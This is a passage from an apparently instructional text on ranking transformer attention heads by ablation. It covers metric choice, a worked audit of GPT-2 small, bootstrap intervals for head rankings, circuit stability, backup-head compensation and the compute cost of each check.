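Matching the score to the intended use can make a large difference. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept ordinary attention in a quarter of the heads of Qwen3-1.7B, replaced the rest with a more efficient kind and retrained the model. When they kept the heads that scored highest on retrieval prompts, the model found a single hidden fact 98.7% of the time. Keeping a fixed quarter of the heads in each layer gave 85.6%, and keeping random heads from the whole model gave 59.4%. Average scores on hard reasoning tests varied much less, from 26.2% to 31.7%.

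Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with narrow prompt variations when looking for the heads behind a behaviour, because these show what each component responds to. They then recommend confirming the result with prompts that vary everything the proposed explanation covers.

Some heads have large effects almost everywhere, so they can top a ranking even if they have little to do with the behaviour being studied. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, measured this in a 1,600-head model that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital records. The test used positions in ordinary prose, where the model wasn't choosing a code, and treated a random letter as the answer. At these positions, 309 heads still had significantly positive effects and 282 had significantly negative ones. Saha Roy then subtracted each head's average effect at these positions from its effect on real choices. Ablating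 the top eight heads in the corrected ranking removed 62% of the model's preference for the first letter of a code, while ablating eight random heads removed almost none.

When a head's function is unknown, a good way to test an explanation is to write it down and then use it to predict which tokens in new text the head will affect. The Claude Haiku 3.5 head seemed to be for multiple-choice questions, but that explanation would probably have failed this test.

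### Huang's audit of GPT-2 small

Huang checked several parts of an ablation study, and the checks changed what the study could conclude. The first problem was the misplaced hook described at the start (a hook is code that intercepts a model's calculations). With this error, the top five heads were all different from those found with the hook in the right place. The faulty program ran without any error message, so Huang added automatic tests to check that the hook zeroes exactly one head's values, leaves the others unchanged and has no effect once removed.

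The next problem was choosing a metric. Huang used 200 word-copying prompts and 200 sums of two numbers from 1 to 20. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the sums. Accuracy on the sums couldn't fall, and accuracy on copying wouldn't change if the right answer became less likely but remained the top answer. The average log-probability of the right answer could still rise or fall on both tasks. It was −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 for sums, which correspond to probabilities of about 44% and 0.06%.

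Huang then ranked the heads by log-probability on half of the copying prompts and tested the top five on the other half. The rank correlation between the two halves was 0.974 across all 144 heads. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected five. Matching the layers matters because four of the selected five are in the first two layers, where a disturbance can affect every later layer.

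| Heads | Mean effect on held-out prompts (nats) | Middle 90% of control sets |
|---|---|---|
| Selected five | 0.412 | |
| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched sets | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No control set of either kind matched the selected heads, so p was 0.001 for both comparisons, the lowest value that 1,000 sets can give. Both comparisons use averages of single-head effects, so they don't show what would happen if all five heads were missing at once.

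To test whether the heads were specific to copying, Huang subtracted their effect on sums from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so about two-thirds of the effect on copying also appeared on sums. Random sets had an average difference of 0.011, and p was 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to one larger run, with 500 examples per task, and to reporting the result either way. In that run, the selected heads still beat both kinds of control set, but the difference between tasks fell to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. The five heads clearly affect copying, but there is no good evidence that they affect it more than other tasks.

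GPT-2 small can't do the sums, so a head's effect on them may only reflect how readily the model writes numbers. A second task that the model can do would be a better test of specificity.

Huang repeated the study on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads. The misplaced hook again selected five different heads, and the correctly selected heads again beat both controls, with an effect of 0.586 nats compared with 0.080 for random sets. This time the effect passed the same test for being specific to copying (p = 0.001). Huang used only zero ablation and one data split, so the results could change with a different ablation method or split.

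The number of control sets also limits how low a p-value can be. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared heads in a vision-language model with 20 random sets, so the lowest possible p was 1/21, or 0.048. It tested 12 settings, and for any result to survive the correction for multiple tests, the smallest p had to be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004, so no result could have passed, however large the effect. Reaching that threshold takes at least 239 sets, and the paper used 250 when it retested two of the settings.

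### Sampling error in a ranking

A correlation of 0.974 describes the whole ranking, but a reader may want to know whether the head in third place could really be tenth. The usual way to estimate this is the bootstrap:

1. Draw as many inputs as the original sample had, at random and with replacement, from the saved results. If several tokens come from one document, draw whole documents.
2. Recalculate every head's score and rank the heads again.
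3. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of each head's ranks.

*Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022) explains that these intervals are too narrow when scores are tied or nearly tied. Near-ties are common among heads because most have effects close to zero. Suppose two heads have the same true effect. One will probably score higher in the original sample by luck, and the bootstrap draws will center on that gap instead of on zero. In about one sample in ten, one head will lead in at least 95% of the draws. Fifty tied heads form 1,225 pairs, so more than 100 pairs could show such a false lead.

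One remedy is to draw fewer inputs each time. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) did this for a ranking of schools, and the intervals became 58% wider on average. Another is to calculate confidence intervals for the differences between heads' scores, wide enough to hold for all pairs at once. If A heads score reliably higher than a given head and B score reliably lower, its rank among n heads is between 1 + A and n − B. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) applies this approach to political parties and shows that it works regardless of the number of ties.

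Sampling error can also change which components a circuit includes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated automated searches for connections on 100 bootstrap samples. Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard index between two resulting circuits was 0.561. Circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their connections. The index was higher, at 0.790, for new datasets of the same kind. Since bootstrap samples are meant to imitate new data, 0.561 may exaggerate the instability.

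The settings mattered even more. In one Llama model, two versions of the same search used different aggregation rules (sum or median) and different replacement values. One found 28 connections and the other found 10, with only three in common. Yet both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so comparing their error rates would not have shown how different they were.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. At that threshold, two top-ten lists of heads would typically share about nine heads.

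The number of inputs a score needs depends on how much the effect varies across inputs. If the standard deviation of the effect is c times its mean, the standard error over n inputs is c/√n of the mean. Reducing the standard error to 20% of the mean takes (c/0.2)² inputs. On two narrow tasks in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that c was often about 0.5 for exact effects and above 1 for gradient estimates. The table also includes heads X and Y from the earlier example.

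| Effect | c | Inputs needed for a 20% error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect of a connection, narrow prompts | About 0.5 | About 6 |
| Gradient estimate of the same effect | Above 1 | More than 25 |
| Head Y: 0.02 nats on every input, with noise of 0.1 | 5 | 625 |
| Head X: 2 nats on 0.5% of inputs | 14 | About 5,000 |

This explains how a ranking can stabilise after a few prompts. Tan and colleagues scored the 448 heads of Qwen3-1.7B on prompts that hide a number or code in a long text. The ranking from six prompts had a correlation of 0.921 with the ranking from 32, and using more than 12 prompts made little difference. Every prompt required the same behaviour, and the corrupted version changed only the hidden answer, so the important heads were needed on every prompt. Six passages of natural text would probably include no cases where a head like X matters.

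When Tan and colleagues changed the length of the text, the top 32 heads stayed much the same, but their individual ranks changed. The important heads for finding long identification codes differed from those for finding numbers, so the researchers combined the results from five kinds of retrieval prompt. A ranking that settles quickly on one kind of prompt may still be wrong for another.

### A procedure, with an example

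The following steps apply to all three purposes:

1. Write down the purpose, the intervention, the metric, the data and the aggregation rule, and test the hook.
2. Save every head's effect on every input, separately for each metric.
3. Plot the distribution of effects for each head.
4. Compare the rankings across metrics and datasets, using rank correlation, top-k overlap and bootstrap intervals.
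5. Look at individual inputs for the heads that move most between rankings.
6. Test the selected heads on new data, alongside matched controls.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of six heads help a model choose the right name in IOI prompts, and which of the six could be removed if the model only had to process web text. The researcher mean-ablates each head on 200 IOI prompts and on 5,000 web tokens, with each token from a different document.

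| Head | Logit difference, name prompts | KL, name prompts | Loss, web text | Mean of worst 1%, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.15 |
| L | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.20 |
| M | 0.02 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.30 |
| Q | −0.50 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 1.00 |
| R | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.40 |
| T | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.11 |

The plots show that heads R and T differ greatly despite their similar average loss. R has an effect of 0.4 nats on 1% of web tokens and none on the rest. T's effects are scattered around 0.005 nats with a standard deviation of 0.04, and noise of that size would by itself make the worst 1% of tokens average about 0.11. When the researcher remeasures the worst tokens with different replacement values, R's effect is still about 0.4 and T's is close to zero.

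The ranking of heads by the size of their effect on the logit difference has a correlation of 0.43 with the KL ranking and only 0.14 with the web-text ranking. R and T swap places on web text in about one in ten bootstrap samples, so the researcher treats them as tied. M moves the most, from fifth on logit difference to first on both KL and web text. On individual prompts, M raises the logits of both names equally, so it helps the model predict that a name comes next but not which one. K drops from first on logit difference to fourth on web text because few web tokens require a choice between two names.

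On 200 new name prompts, K, L and Q have effects of 0.88, 0.55 and −0.48, while the effects of matched sets of other heads rarely exceed 0.10 in either direction. The researcher can conclude that K and L help the model choose the right name and that Q hinders it. For web text, R and T are the first candidates for pruning, unless the 1% of tokens that depend on R are important to users. R would also be the easiest head to study next, since its effects are concentrated on about 50 tokens.

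A complete report of one result could read: "Mean ablation of head K, using the average over IOI prompts, lowered the logit difference by 0.88 on 200 held-out prompts (95% interval 0.82 to 0.94)." Researchers should publish the saved effects with it so that readers can apply a different aggregation rule.

### What to conclude when metrics disagree

If the gap between two rankings is larger than sampling error, the pattern of disagreement often suggests an explanation.

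| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Large KL, logit difference near zero | The head affects something other than the choice between the two answers | See which tokens change in probability |
| Large KL, loss near zero | The head changes predictions without improving them on average | Compare inputs where it helps and hurts |
| Log-probability changes, accuracy doesn't | The answers are too far from the threshold to change | Report a change in confidence |
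| Patching improves the logit difference but lowers the right answer's log-probability | The patch may only be doing damage | Check the two answers separately |
| Large mean absolute effect, signed mean near zero | Effects cancel, or the measurement is noisy | Measure again with other replacements |

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest putting the results in one table, with a row for each experiment and a column for each metric. They consider agreement between metrics stronger evidence than any single metric. When metrics disagree because they measure different things, the report should base its conclusion on the metric that fits the purpose and still include the others.

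It's important to choose that metric before seeing the results. Five metrics and three datasets give 15 rankings. If these were unrelated, a useless head among 144 would have a 41% chance of reaching the top five in at least one of them.

### Compensation by other heads

None of these checks corrects for the way other parts of the model compensate when a head is removed. This happens on held-out data and under every metric, so a score can be precise and reproducible and still understate what the head does in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues found that later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit when they ablated attention layers in the middle of a model. If the same happened with single heads, a head that adds 1 logit could score 0.3 and rank below a head that adds 0.4 but isn't compensated for.

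The score also can't show how the compensation works. Suppose head A adds 1 to the right answer's logit. A later head might add 0.7 only when A is missing, or it might always subtract 70% of whatever A adds, so that removing A also removes the subtraction. Removing A lowers the logit by 0.3 in both cases. This is a fair measure of what A adds to the intact model's output in the second case, but it is much too low in the first.

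Researchers disagree about which explanation is more common. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for the standing subtraction. They gradually weakened a signal in four models and measured how much later components contributed to true-or-false answers. For 68 of 81 components, the contribution changed in proportion to the signal rather than switching on at some point, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads they could test also responded in proportion to the signal, and all seven opposed it.

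Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup, a head that does nothing until another is removed, can look the same as a useless head in any score calculated from the intact model one head at a time. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank the candidates by how much the effect of ablating them grows.

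On IOI, the test was to remove the three name movers and look for the eight known backups. A backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single-head ablation. Removing three other heads instead, which did similar damage, lowered the figure to 40%, so the method works only if the researcher already knows which main heads to remove.

Another option is to hold the outputs of later attention layers at their original values while patching, as Tan and colleagues did, so that later heads can't respond. This helps find heads that contribute to a behaviour. For pruning, the ordinary ablation score is more relevant, because the other heads can also compensate in the pruned model. Removing the chosen heads together is still essential, in case some of them compensate for each other when removed one at a time.

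### What each check costs

Once the effects are saved, most of the checks need no further model runs. The table gives the number of passes through the dataset for GPT-2 small.

| Check | Additional passes |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head once | 144, plus one for the intact model |
| More metrics, plots and bootstrap intervals | None, if calculated from saved outputs |
| Random control sets, using single-head effects | None |
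| A second dataset | 145 |
| A second type of ablation | 144 |
| Removing 1,000 control sets as groups | 1,000 |
| Gong and colleagues' method, with three heads removed | 284, or 142 if the single-head results are saved |
| Removing every pair of heads | 10,296 |

The checks run quickly on a small model, so there is little reason to skip them. Huang's whole study of GPT-2 small took 199 seconds on a desktop-class processor without a graphics card, and the larger run took 429 seconds.

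Ablating every head takes longer in larger models because they have more heads and each pass is slower. Saha Roy's prompts were over 100,000 tokens long, so Saha Roy first screened all 1,600 heads with a gradient estimate, then used exact ablation mainly on the top 40 at each position. *ObserverBench* (2026) ranked 784 heads by their attention to the relevant value and ablated only the top 32. It selected eight of these using the lower ends of their bootstrap intervals, then confirmed them against matched controls on 256 new prompts. Screening avoided 752 of the 784 ablations, but it would miss a head that matters without attending to that value. Screening can find good candidates, but a low screening score doesn't show that a head is unimportant.
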